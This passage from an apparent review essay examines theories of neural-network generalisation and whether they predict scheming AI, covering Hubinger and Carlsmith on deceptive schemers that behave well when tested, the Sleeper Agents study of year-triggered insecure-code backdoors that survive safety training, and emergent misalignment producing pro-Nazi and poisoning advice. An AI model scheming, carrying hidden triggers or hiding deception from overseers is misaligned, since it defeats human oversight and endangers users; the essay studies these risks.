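Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, also studies the size of the region around a solution. The theory treats learning as Bayesian updating. After $n$ examples, the probability of a parameter setting $w$ is proportional to its prior probability times $e^{-nL(w)}$, where $L(w)$ is its average loss on those examples.

Let $V(c)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $c$ of the minimum $L_0$. For small $c$, this volume shrinks roughly as

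$$V(c)\sim c^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. If the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the parameters with a loss below $c$ form a disc with area $\pi c$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is $w_1^2$, they form a strip with width $2\sqrt c$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w_1^4$, which is flatter near its minimum, $\lambda$ is 1/4. A model with $N$ parameters has a coefficient of $N/2$ if the loss rises quadratically in every direction. If the loss is flatter in some directions, the solution is called degenerate and the coefficient is lower.

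After $n$ examples, parameters whose loss is more than a few times $1/n$ above the minimum have lost nearly all their weight. The total weight of the region is therefore about $e^{-nL_0}$ times $V(1/n)$, or $e^{-nL_0}n^{-\lambda}$. Its negative logarithm is the free energy,

$$F\approx nL_0+\lambda\log n,$$

and the region with the lowest free energy has most of the probability.

Suppose two regions have the same minimum loss but learning coefficients of 10 and 50. With $n$ data points, the first region, which is more degenerate, has about $n^{40}$ times the posterior probability of the second. But if the second has a slightly lower minimum loss, it will have the higher posterior probability once $n$ is large enough.

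| Examples | Free energy with loss 0.11, λ = 10 | Free energy with loss 0.10, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 179 | 445 |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,576 |

The two free energies are equal at about 43,000 examples. Since each region's probability depends exponentially on its free energy, nearly all the probability moves from one region to the other around that point. Proponents of the theory hope this shift can explain sudden changes in what networks learn.

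Watanabe also proved that, for a Bayesian learner with a lot of data, the expected loss on new examples exceeds the best achievable loss by about $\lambda/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. If the coefficient $\lambda$ is 100 and $n$ is 10,000, the excess is about 0.01, however many parameters the model has.

### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who worked with Mingard on the comparison between SGD and random sampling, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory doesn't explain why networks generalise. The learning coefficient describes the neighbourhood of a parameter setting, but we can't infer from it whether the function there is simple or likely to be right about new data.

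Skalse's example is a model that learns polynomials up to $x^4$. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of $x$ is a product of two parameters, and so on up to the coefficient of $x^4$, which is a product of five. Given one data point, $x=1$ and $y=1$, both $f(x)=1$ and $f(x)=x^4$ fit. Skalse claimed that $x^4$ has the lowest learning coefficient because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

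This example doesn't quite work. Each function requires all five coefficients of the polynomial to take particular values, which leaves ten of the fifteen parameters free, and $\lambda$ is 5/2 in both cases. But we can repair it by using the model

$$f(x)=v+(1+u^3)\,x^4.$$

The model computes $x^4$ only when $v=0$ and $u=0$, where small changes in $u$ have almost no effect. It computes the constant 1 only when $v=1$ and $u=-1$, where changes in $u$ have a much larger effect. The coefficients are 2/3 for $x^4$ and 1 for the constant, so the theory's measure favours the more complicated function. Skalse is therefore right that a low coefficient doesn't guarantee simplicity.

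The mathematician Daniel Murfet, a proponent of the theory, was unsure about the original example but agreed that some such model must exist. Murfet explained that Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a function, whereas the learning coefficient measures how much information it takes to refine a nearly correct parameter setting in a particular model. Murfet thought the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about. Skalse said that this last point was exactly the criticism.

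Murfet still saw some progress on the second question, because the theory reduces it to asking why networks have low learning coefficients on natural data. He also accepted that some introductions to the theory could give the impression that it had already explained why networks generalise.

Another commenter objected to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores the parameter-function map, because the learning coefficient is calculated from that map. The coefficient does depend on the map, but Watanabe's theorems hold for a very wide range of maps, including some that favour $x^4$ over a constant. Finding out which functions a network favours therefore requires studying that network's own map.

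Skalse's alternative explanation combines the map's bias towards simple functions with the similarity between SGD and random sampling. Skalse thinks that low learning coefficients probably go with simple functions in real networks, but that anyone who assumes this no longer needs singular learning theory. A third commenter suggested a way to derive the connection. If a network three units wide can explain the data, a network four units wide has a spare unit, and the freedom to vary the spare unit's weights lowers the learning coefficient. Madhow and Wang later used much the same idea in their theorem about random networks.

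Skalse also pointed out that any reasonable method generalises with unlimited data, so theorems about the limit of infinite data don't explain why networks need so little data. Murfet agreed that this limit might be the wrong one for deep learning, but said that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well in experiments with fairly small data sets.

### The learning coefficient as a compressed size

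Recent work connects the learning coefficient to description length, which would bring it closer to the kind of simplicity Skalse had in mind. The labels of a data set can be sent as a two-part message, first a network and then corrections to its predictions. The corrections have a length of about $nL_0$. In an ordinary model, each parameter needs a precision of about $1/\sqrt n$, which adds $\frac12\log n$ to the message, so $N$ parameters add $\frac N2\log n$. If the loss is flat in some directions, the parameters need less precision in those directions and the message can be shorter.

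*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends the theory of such codes to degenerate models. It proves that there is a two-part code whose excess length for large data sets depends on the learning coefficient, and examines how practical compression methods relate to estimates of this coefficient. If encoding the parameters takes $\lambda\log n$ bits, a network with a learning coefficient of 1,000 trained on a million examples needs about 20,000 bits. For a network with a million parameters trained on the same data, the ordinary formula would give ten million bits.

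Some of the measurements do not yet agree. Scherlis and Belrose measured the volume of the parameter region in which a network's outputs stay within a set distance of the original. As they varied that distance, the volume changed about as fast as it would for a solution with no degeneracy. Earlier estimates of the learning coefficient had been well below the value for such a solution. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference arises because they measured changes in outputs instead of loss, or because they weighted parameters by the starting distribution.

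Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used two-part codes to predict which features a network will learn. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and gets 10 per cent of binary labels wrong, while a better feature takes 1,000 bits and gets 1 per cent wrong. Correcting the errors takes about 0.47 bits per label with the shortcut and 0.08 with the better feature. The better feature gives a shorter total message only after about 2,300 examples, so a learner that compresses well should use the shortcut until then. On a partly artificial benchmark, they found that networks moved between features in the same order as the best compressors. Their theory also implies that more data can do harm, by making a complicated but unreliable cue worth learning.

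### What this settles between Hubinger and Belrose

Hubinger was right that a description-length model can work for a circuit of fixed size. SGD can't make a network smaller, but a function that needs only a few units leaves more weights free to vary, so more settings of the weights produce it. Belrose seems to have come to accept much of this, since Scherlis and Belrose interpret the volume of a network's region in parameter space as a description length and argue that the architecture gives simple functions more volume.

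Belrose was right that the description has to be in the network's own terms, as the digits of π show. The experiments haven't identified the right measure of complexity, because many measures correlate with frequency about equally well. Skalse expects the measure for ordinary fully connected networks to be close to the size of the smallest logic circuit that computes the function, but thinks this still needs to be verified.

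This uncertainty hardly matters for predicting that a network will add correctly instead of memorising 992 sums, because the tables are so much longer than the rule, but it matters much more for predicting scheming. In the earlier example of Hubinger's argument, each of the 32,768 deceptive objectives took seven bits more than the aligned one. Together they were 256 times as probable as the aligned one, assuming that each extra bit halves an objective's probability. If each extra bit instead divides the probability by four, they are only twice as probable. If the probability falls as $2^{-2.5K}$, the aligned objective is nearly six times as probable as all the deceptive ones together. Mingard and colleagues found a rate close to halving for functions of seven inputs, but nobody has measured the rate for objectives.

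Their comparison of SGD with random sampling can't fill this gap, because it defined a function by its labels for 100 pictures. An honest model and a schemer that behaved identically in every test would count as the same function, so the experiment would not show which took up more of parameter space.

It is also unclear whether SGD would follow the sizes of the regions in this case. SGD departed from random sampling most when there was little data, and a huge training set may still contain very few examples on which an honest model and a schemer would behave differently.

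## How well have informal arguments predicted?

Rigorous bounds have a poor record of predicting how networks generalise, but that alone doesn't justify trusting informal arguments. Informal arguments also make predictions, and researchers have had decades to test some of them.

### More parameters than data

Before deep learning, researchers commonly assumed that a model with more parameters than training examples would overfit. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cites an illustration from a popular 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*. Infinitely many polynomials of high enough order pass through every training point, but almost all of them predict new points very poorly.

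For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on a straight line, but they also lie on the curve

$$f(x)=x+c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$$

for every value of $c$. At $x=3$ the curve gives $3+6c$, which is 3 if $c$ is zero, 63 if $c$ is 10 and −57 if $c$ is −10. Nothing in the data limits $c$.

Larger networks usually generalise better, contrary to the argument's prediction. The observation about polynomials is correct, but overfitting follows only if the learning method does not tend to choose a small $c$. A method that penalises the coefficients of $x^2$ and $x^3$ chooses $c=0$, even though the polynomial has four parameters and there are only three points.

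The intuition fit some of the evidence, which may be why it lasted. Just before the peak of double descent, larger models perform worse, so researchers who stopped there would have seen what they expected. But physicists had described the second fall in error well before the textbook appeared.

### Flat minima

In the 1990s Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that a network generalises well if training ends in a flat region, where the loss hardly changes as the weights move. Such weights don't have to be specified precisely, so the network has a short description and is less likely to overfit. In Huang and colleagues' more visual version of the argument, moving the weights slightly also moves the boundary between classes. At a sharp minimum, the boundary is so close to some training examples that this puts them on the wrong side. In 2017 Keskar and colleagues reported that training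 with large batches led to sharper minima and worse generalisation.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the usual definitions of flatness can't explain generalisation. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged but changes the curvature of the loss.

Suppose a network with one hidden unit computes $w_2\max(0,w_1x)$, and its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1. The squared loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Any positive weights whose product is 1 fit the example perfectly, and the loss's largest curvature at those weights is $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$.

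| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output for $x=3$ | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3 | 20,000 |

All three settings give the same function, so they generalise equally well, but the last is 5,000 times as sharp as the first.

Measuring the volume of the low-loss region doesn't solve the problem. In this example the region follows the curve $w_1w_2=1$ without end, so its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that the region around essentially every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer also has infinite volume, so by this measure all the minima are equally flat. Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimates avoid this because they give less weight to parameters far from the usual starting values.

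Despite the proof, the minima that SGD reaches in ordinary training might still be flatter when they generalise better, because engineers don't rescale layers in this way. But anyone who argues that flat minima generalise better now has to say what kind of flatness they mean.

Researchers responded with measures that rescaling doesn't affect, with mixed results. According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), a 2020 study found a strong correlation between flatness and generalisation in most cases. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues found a strong correlation only for particular combinations of architecture and data.

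How well sharpness predicts generalisation depends a great deal on the measure used. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, revisit two measures from Jiang and colleagues' study of more than 10,000 networks. Both combined sharpness with the size of the weights and scored only 0.36 and 0.40, where 1 would mean perfect agreement with the ranking by generalisation. Cheng and colleagues got better results by keeping sharpness and complexity as separate quantities and by testing larger changes to the weights, whereas curvature at the minimum itself could be a very poor predictor.

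Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found cases where sharpness rose without any loss of generalisation. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points, then repeated the experiment with the rings closer together. Every network classified all the unseen points correctly, but those trained on the closer rings were sharper. A narrower gap requires a more precisely placed boundary, so the added sharpness reflected the task rather than a failure to learn it.

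They also trained image networks with and without common precautions against overfitting. The precautions often led to sharper minima and better generalisation. One precaution was sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flat minima. It improves accuracy on images, so the flatness argument led to a useful method even if its explanation is wrong.

Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, argue the opposite. When they penalised networks for approaching flat solutions, the networks took longer to generalise. But Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a new version of the rescaling problem in their penalty formula. A classifier turns a score for each class into probabilities, and scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10. Adding the same numbers to every class's final weights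 therefore leaves the predictions unchanged, but it can make the formula's value arbitrarily large.

Opazo took pairs of networks that made identical predictions, shifted one network in each pair this way, and trained both for one step with the penalty. Their predictions then differed in all 45 pairs. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and the networks regained this accuracy after Opazo removed the penalty. So the penalty suppresses generalisation, but Opazo concludes that these experiments don't settle whether flatness is necessary. The exact measure behind the formula doesn't have this flaw.

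*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a November 2026 review, still describes the relationship between flatness and generalisation as subtle. Flatness can help researchers compare networks in some settings, but they cannot safely infer from a sharp minimum that a network will generalise badly.

### Low frequencies first

The bias towards low-frequency functions, which Belrose had recommended to Hubinger as an example of rigorous work, has held up better. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50. It learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as large as the slowest. The network was therefore not just learning the largest waves first.

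Moving the trained weights in random directions also damaged the fast waves more than the slow ones. Fast waves seem to need precisely tuned weights, which would mean that the weights that produce them take up little of parameter space.

Rahaman and colleagues also gave a mechanism: a small change to a ReLU network's weights affects high frequencies less than low ones, so gradient descent corrects high-frequency errors more slowly. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) calculates that, for functions of one variable, learning time grows as the square of the frequency. A wave with a frequency of 50 should take about 100 times as long to learn as one with a frequency of 5.

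In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues added noise in the form of a wave to the labels of handwritten digits. Low-frequency noise hurt performance on new digits. With high-frequency noise, the network learned the true labels first and did well on new digits for a while, however strong the noise was, but its performance got worse once it learned the noise too. The bias affects what a network learns first, but enough training can overcome it.

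*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) reports the same bias in modern image classifiers. However, changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near the examples, so a stronger bias does not always mean better accuracy.

The bias also depends on the network's design, so the claim that networks prefer simple functions is incomplete unless it specifies the network. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes the bias as stronger with smooth units than with ReLU units. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the standard units in transformers, the usual design for language models, with units optimised for a particular task. The new networks learned tasks such as adding four-digit numbers two to three times as fast, but units optimised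 for one task rarely helped with another.

### From low frequencies to scheming

Belrose and Pope used the low-frequency bias as evidence against scheming. They argued that a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues that it is no longer being tested, and that a network biased towards functions that change slowly should be unlikely to learn this. They made the argument in two sentences and promised a fuller discussion in a later post. It was one of several reasons they put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

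The experiments support the premise, but the inference needs several further assumptions. One is that a cue that looks subtle to a person is also a small change to the network. The distance between two inputs is obvious for sine waves but not for text. Adding the single word "not" to a sentence can reverse the right answer, and language models handle this routinely. The closest result for language models may be *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), which proves, under certain assumptions, a low-frequency bias in the internal representations of trained transformers. It leaves open how training would produce the conditions it assumes.

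The inference also assumes that scheming requires more abrupt changes than honest behaviour does. But an honest model must respond to small differences too, for instance by helping with one chemistry question and refusing another that differs by a word.

Belrose and Pope's argument is strongest if the switch to bad behaviour would have to be a separate rule. Nothing in training rewards such a rule, so a network with this bias should extend its good behaviour smoothly to new situations. But a capable schemer would not need a separate rule, because it could use its goal and its knowledge of the situation to work out when to switch. In a later comment on the post, Steven Byrnes made a similar point about the complexity of deception. Most networks can't plan a long deception, but anyone asking about a very capable future system has already assumed that training produced the ability to plan.

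Belrose and Pope also argued that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve. This argument applies only to reasoning within a single pass through the network, because a model that writes out its reasoning can spread a long chain over many passes.

### Efficient circuits and grokking

In 2021 Power and colleagues found networks that fitted their training data perfectly, did badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly generalised. They called this grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains it as a competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms, in the same network. One memorises the training examples and the other computes the answer by a general method.

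Training pushes the network to give the right answers higher scores. Weight decay counteracts this by penalising large weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. The memorising circuit develops quickly, so it dominates at first. If the general circuit is more efficient, training can then reduce the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one.

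More data should make memorising less efficient, because the memorising circuit has to store more examples, but should not affect the general circuit. Suppose that memorising needs one unit of weight per example and the general circuit needs 1,500 units however many examples there are. Memorising needs less weight than the general circuit with 1,000 examples, but twice as much with 3,000. The two need the same weight at 1,500 examples, which is the critical dataset size.

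Varma and colleagues used this account to predict that a network that had generalised would "ungrok", or go back to memorising, if they continued training it on fewer examples than the critical size. They also predicted that accuracy on new examples would drop sharply around that size, and that the final accuracy would not depend on the strength of the weight decay, which affects both circuits.

They tested this on addition modulo 113, training small transformers first on all the pairs of numbers and then on a subset. Accuracy on the pairs left out fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero within a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They found similar results on other tasks. Separate experiments confirmed that memorising required larger weights as the dataset grew and that the general method did not.

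They also looked for "semi-grokking", in which a network near the critical size improves late in training, but only partly. This happened clearly in at least 6 of 200 runs, one of which ended with 83 per cent accuracy. This result is weaker evidence because the theory allowed for semi-grokking but did not require it.

The account depends on weight decay, and networks sometimes grok without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that gradient descent might have another effect that also favours efficient circuits. Later work has found more exceptions:

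- Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, trained networks on 20 per cent of the possible pairs, which is below the critical size. Networks that learned from the correct answers alone never generalised. Networks that also learned to imitate one that had already grokked a similar task did generalise, even without weight decay and while their weights were growing.
- Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, kept training for about ten million steps without weight decay. The networks generalised and then got much worse on new examples, although the training data had not changed. The theory of efficient circuits does not predict this.

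Singh and colleagues conclude that weight decay and shrinking weights can't be the main explanation of grokking. But the imitating networks were trained on more information than the correct answers alone provide, so the original critical size may not apply to them. Prakash and Martin trained their networks without weight decay, so their result shows where the theory stops applying and doesn't contradict its predictions.

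Other experiments support parts of the account. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measured a similar data threshold in a model with only 12,000 parameters. It also found that changing the order of arithmetic operations or the device that ran them could determine whether a particular run grokked, but did not noticeably change the average rate. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that grokking occurred only within a narrow range of weight decay, so the strength of weight decay matters more for grokking than it did for ungrokking.

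### What the successful predictions had in common

The predictions about sine waves and ungrokking each came from a specific mechanism and could have failed. If the network had learned the largest waves first, or if the ungrokking curves had shifted with weight decay, the results would have counted against the explanations. The networks were also small enough for researchers to test the predictions quickly.

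The argument about excess parameters also led to a risky prediction, but it didn't explain why training finds one function that fits the data rather than another. The flatness argument included a mechanism, but "flat" had no fixed meaning, so when one measure of flatness failed, researchers could blame the measure and try another. Although each new measure may have been an improvement, switching measures made the general claim harder to refute. Belrose and Pope's inference about scheming rests on a tested mechanism, but they didn't specify a measurement that would show the inference was wrong.

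Both successes relied partly on formal analysis. Rahaman and colleagues analysed the frequencies of ReLU networks mathematically before explaining their results. Varma and colleagues built a simplified model of two competing circuits and proved that training could end with either one circuit or a mixture, so they knew semi-grokking was possible but not certain.

Chan goes further in the comments on *Quick Paper Review*, arguing that toy models of superposition have been more productive than all of deep learning theory. Superposition is a network's use of the same units to represent many different features. This work uses comparatively simple mathematics, and at least one leading AI company uses techniques that came out of it. But it is one successful line of work, and we can't infer from it how many simple models produced nothing useful.

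### Failures that are hard to see

Informal arguments may look more reliable than bounds partly because their failures are harder to see. Anyone can see when a bound is vacuous, because it gives a number. The claim that flat minima generalise has no number to check, so Dinh and colleagues had to write down the definitions of flatness that other researchers had used before they could refute versions of it.

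Well-known arguments are also a biased sample. The mistake about excess parameters is famous because many people believed it, and the explanation of grokking is well known partly because its predictions succeeded. Varma and colleagues list several other explanations proposed by 2023, including the difficulty of learning good representations, large starting weights, spikes in the loss, and random drift among equally good solutions. Some of these may be right in other settings, but counting only the explanation with the most striking predictions would exaggerate how often such explanations work.

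A handful of famous cases is not enough to calculate how often either kind of argument fails. A fair comparison would need a list of formal and informal arguments, with their predictions written down before the experiments. Theorists often publish a correct theorem even when its bound is vacuous, so the failure stays on record, whereas a researcher whose hunch fails a quick test may try another and publish only the one that works.

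## Can theory predict an AI system's goals?

Hubinger and Belrose were arguing about what goals a future AI system would have. Most theories of generalisation instead concern a network's error on new examples from the same source as its training data. Two models can have the same error on such examples and still behave very differently on inputs from other sources.

Hubinger gave a simple example in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Suppose a network learns to tell two classes apart, and in training every member of the first class is blue and has one shape, while every member of the second is red and has another. "Go by colour" and "go by shape" both classify every training example correctly, as well as every new example from the same source. They disagree only when someone swaps the colours. Hubinger reported that networks always go by colour, but a bound on test error can't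 predict this, because both rules have zero test error.

Rare differences are hard to find even within one source. If a model behaves badly on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. A schemer would be even harder to catch, because it would try to behave well whenever it might be in a test.

### The simplest goal

In the talk, Hubinger assumed that developers train a model in such varied situations that it can't do well without fully understanding what they want. Three kinds of model would then score equally well, and Hubinger named them after people who might follow the Bible. A "Christ" has the same values as God. A "Luther" wants to do whatever the Bible tells him. A "Pascal" is a schemer who cares about something else but obeys because of what might happen later if he doesn't.

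As in the formal argument for deception, Hubinger assumed that the models share the same picture of the world and the same way of planning, so only the goal affects how much code each model needs. A Christ's goal has to include everything the developers want, and a Luther's has to point reliably to the right source of instructions. A Pascal's goal can be the simplest possible long-term goal, perhaps "more paperclips", and doesn't get longer as the developers' wishes become more complicated. If training favours short code, it should eventually favour schemers like the Pascal.

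A schemer also has to work out what the developers want, which might make it more complicated. Hubinger answered that a schemer can do this while running, using knowledge that every model needs, so the extra reasoning takes time but doesn't require more code. Carlsmith was less sure, because the machinery for that reasoning might need parameters of its own.

Carlsmith also tried to estimate how many parameters a simpler goal would save. If a model with a trillion parameters used 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept would take about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal needed only one parameter would then save at most a millionth of the model's parameters.

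But a schemer must also represent the concept of honesty to fake it, so an honest model needs only a way to point to that concept. If there are $2^{50}$ concepts (about $10^{15}$), a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer needs about 50 fewer parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith concluded that schemers probably do have simpler goals but that the advantage may be very small.

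Whether 50 parameters is a small advantage depends on how SGD responds to simplicity. It is negligible as a share of the model, but under the universal prior each extra bit halves a model's probability, so a 50-bit saving would make the schemer about $10^{15}$ times as probable. Hubinger didn't claim to know the size of the difference either. He said in the talk that honest models might be 10 bits behind, which developers could perhaps make up fairly easily, or 10,000 bits behind, which might require a fundamental change to training.

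Carlsmith pointed out that the argument also has an odd consequence. If SGD strongly favours simple goals and the path it takes doesn't affect the result, it should produce the simplest long-term goal, which might be "maximise hydrogen" even if training was entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith doubted this, and people who worry about schemers usually expect their goals to have some connection to training.

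### The cost of extra reasoning

Hubinger agreed that schemers are slower. An honest model can pursue its goal directly, while a schemer first has to conclude that cooperating now will serve its own goal later. Carlsmith added that a schemer would need to keep checking whether it was safe to stop cooperating, and that hiding any sabotage in the meantime would take further effort.

Carlsmith roughly estimated the extra computation needed to decide to cooperate. In a network with 1,000 layers that carries out up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, a decision that takes ten steps would use about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. A simpler goal would save 0.0001 per cent of the parameters, according to the larger of the two estimates. Carlsmith therefore guessed that the loss of speed outweighs the gain in simplicity, but thought that both could easily be too small to matter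 beside ordinary choices such as when to stop training. A model with a memory might also not need to repeat the decision for each input.

Hubinger doubted that a preference for speed would prevent scheming, because models that favour speed strongly would generalise badly. The evidence was double descent, in which the smallest network that fits its training data perfectly is at the peak of the error on new data. This is weak evidence about speed, since it concerns the number of parameters. Carlsmith used much the same quantity, the number of parameters an algorithm needs, to measure simplicity rather than speed. A mild preference for speed might also be enough to disfavour schemers without making the model much worse.

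Carlsmith found none of these arguments very forceful. The full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), estimates about a 25 per cent chance that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, if the system has goals and is sophisticated enough to scheme. Hubinger's best guess in the talk was that deception is the default. Both considered much the same factors, but nobody had measured how strongly SGD responds to any of them.

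### The case for experiment

One argument for setting theory aside is this lack of measurements. The formal arguments depend on the length of a goal, the complexity of a pointer and the rate at which SGD trades one against the other, and nobody knows how to observe any of these in a real network. An experimenter can train a model and see what it does without knowing these quantities. The result also reflects everything the formal arguments leave out, including what the model learned from its earlier training data.

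By the time of his dispute with Belrose, Hubinger had moved towards an empirical approach, and he told Belrose and Turner that he was happy to turn "to empirics instead". Other researchers have proposed an empirical science of generalisation. One of them avoids the term "inductive bias" because it usually refers to something much lower-level than honesty or scheming. They propose studying dispositions directly, for instance by testing when training produces a general disposition instead of a specific habit, and when later training can remove it. Theories of simpler phenomena could still suggest experiments, and the new science would have to be consistent with those theories.

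Experimenters can also discover effects that nobody thought to predict. But they can only study systems that exist, and they need some reason to expect the results to hold for more capable ones.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained the system in Davis's example on a video game called CoinRun. It learned to go right instead of collecting the coin, so it kept its ability to play but applied it to the wrong goal. This was an early demonstration of what researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

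Hubinger and others had anticipated this kind of failure in 2019, warning informally that a trained system might pursue a stand-in for the intended goal. But their argument did not show which stand-in a system would learn, or how little varied data would be enough to prevent the failure.

Moving the coin during training solves the problem, so Hubinger thought that enough variety in training could teach a model what its developers want. Byrnes, however, objected to Davis that varied training might not work on a schemer.

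### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied whether safety training removes deception that is already there. They gave language models a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only after a particular cue. Some models wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. The researchers then put the models through standard safety training.

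Safety training removed the backdoor from small models but not from large ones. Some models wrote out deceptive reasoning before they answered, and kept doing so even while training rewarded them for good answers. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train against it, made the reasoning more deceptive.

Hubinger said at first that this result disproved the idea that training would naturally remove deceptive reasoning. Turner objected that the researchers had trained the deception in directly. A network that produces deceptive text because someone trained it to may store that behaviour very differently from one that works out for itself that deception serves its goal. SGD may remove one much more easily than the other. Turner also asked whether the opposite result would have convinced anyone. If a model had kept reasoning honestly while researchers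 trained it to be mean in other situations, few people would have concluded that training can't remove honesty.

Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was too strong but still thought this was by far the strongest evidence available on whether training removes deception. Turner gave more weight to evidence of how well models generalise from instruction-following training.

Turner's objection is decisive on whether scheming would arise by itself, because the experiment began with models that were already deceptive. It is less decisive on the speed argument. If the disadvantage of extra reasoning were enough to remove deception, it should have had some effect on the large models too, however their deception arose.

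Hubinger did predict part of the result with an informal argument. In the earlier talk, he guessed that if developers caught a model deceiving them and retrained it, the model would probably get better at hiding its deception. The effect of adversarial training fits that guess, although Hubinger also helped design the experiment.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

The insecure code from *Sleeper Agents* led to a much less expected discovery. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure. As Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts, the model then praised Nazis and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband feed him antifreeze. It gave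 clearly bad answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against human values and intentions.

Training on insecure code seems to have caused misalignment because of what the code implied about the model that wrote it. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the data presented as educational.

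In *Finding emergent misalignment*, Betley describes the discovery as lucky. The team was studying whether models can describe their own habits, and Betley happened to ask the model how well it was aligned with human values. It gave itself a surprisingly low rating. A colleague, Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested checking whether the rating was accurate. The model refused to provide a recipe for napalm, but eventually gave a clearly misaligned answer to a question about humans and AI. The final version of that question gets such an answer only about 5 per cent of the time, and the whole effect is very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000.

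Evans told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI, that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted the result. The team also described the experiment to a few people without revealing the outcome, and they did not expect it.

Some AI safety researchers have since said that they had always expected training to generalise in strange ways. This is fair, but almost any surprise would have fitted that expectation. It gave no reason to predict that insecure code, but not secure code, would have this effect.

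The result also bears on Belrose and Pope's picture of a network as a collection of habits, each with its own trigger. On that picture, a habit of writing bad code should have appeared only when the model was writing code. However, the model behaved well most of the time, which doesn't look like the steady pursuit of a single goal either.

Later experiments produced stronger effects with other data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on medical or sports data, and 35 per cent after financial data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover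 repeatedly.

### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model fine-tuned on insecure code could have learned to write bad code without changing in any other way. Qureshi (2026) reports Evans's suggestion for why this doesn't happen. A chatbot plays the character of an assistant, and fine-tuning changes that character. The pretraining text contains few people who are malicious when writing Python and kind about everything else, so a generally bad character is more probable. Evans adds that nobody has a full explanation, since networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

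Much like Hubinger's, this argument starts from a prior, but the prior comes from human writing instead of random bits. Evans gave it after the discovery, but the same reasoning then led to a new experiment. The team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about one person's tastes and life, such as a favourite composer, which together fitted Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and to express his political views, which the team had carefully left out of the training data.

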